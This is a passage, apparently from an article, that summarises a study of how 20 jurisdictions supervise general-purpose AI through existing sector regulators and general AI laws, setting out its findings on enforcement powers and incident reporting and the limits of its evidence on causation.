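Existing institutions also do most of the supervising. Of 144 public bodies with a role, only 31 were created for AI, and four of those have or would have enforcement powers, including one that exists only in a Kenyan bill. Schwab and colleagues attribute the preference for older bodies to those bodies' existing powers. A financial supervisor that writes to its licensed banks can expect them to comply, even if the letter is formally only guidance. Fifteen of the 21 provisions on financial services are of this kind.

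Existing regulators can oversee only firms in their own sectors, and often only for the purposes of their existing rules. For example, a duty to report suspicious transactions does not cover a model failure that involves no suspicious transaction. Only four of the 97 sector provisions call for evaluating the general-purpose model itself, and none of the four is enforceable. A general law does not always fill such gaps. South Korea's AI Basic Act has no channel for reporting serious incidents, and the only one the researchers found in the country is in voluntary guidelines for financial companies.

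These figures describe how governments regulate general-purpose AI but are much weaker evidence of why. The study compares rules as they stood on one date, so it cannot show that an early sector rule led to a later general law or prevented one. It also leaves out rules that don't concern general-purpose models, including most of the permissions that matter here, such as test permits for cars and clearances for diagnostic software. The researchers recorded a link between two instruments only if one named the other, so an influence that left no citation would not appear. They chose the 20 jurisdictions deliberately, partly for the languages they could read, and warn against generalizing from them.

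A simple comparison within the sample counts against the idea that sector rules replace general ones. South Korea, Taiwan and France have sector instruments and are also subject to a general AI law. Chile, Nigeria, South Africa and Switzerland have neither a sector instrument in the study nor a general AI law in force. If sector rules usually removed the need for a general law, few countries would have both, and most countries without a general law would have sector rules.

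Brazil better fits the idea that narrow rules reduce the pressure for a general law. Its general AI bill has been before the legislature for more than three years, while binding rules for courts, elections and criminal cases are already in force. But the bill could be slow because those rules reduced the pressure to pass it, or because legislators disagree about it, and the same uncertainty exists in the United States. Interviews with legislators and successive drafts of the bill would be better evidence of the cause than a count of provisions.
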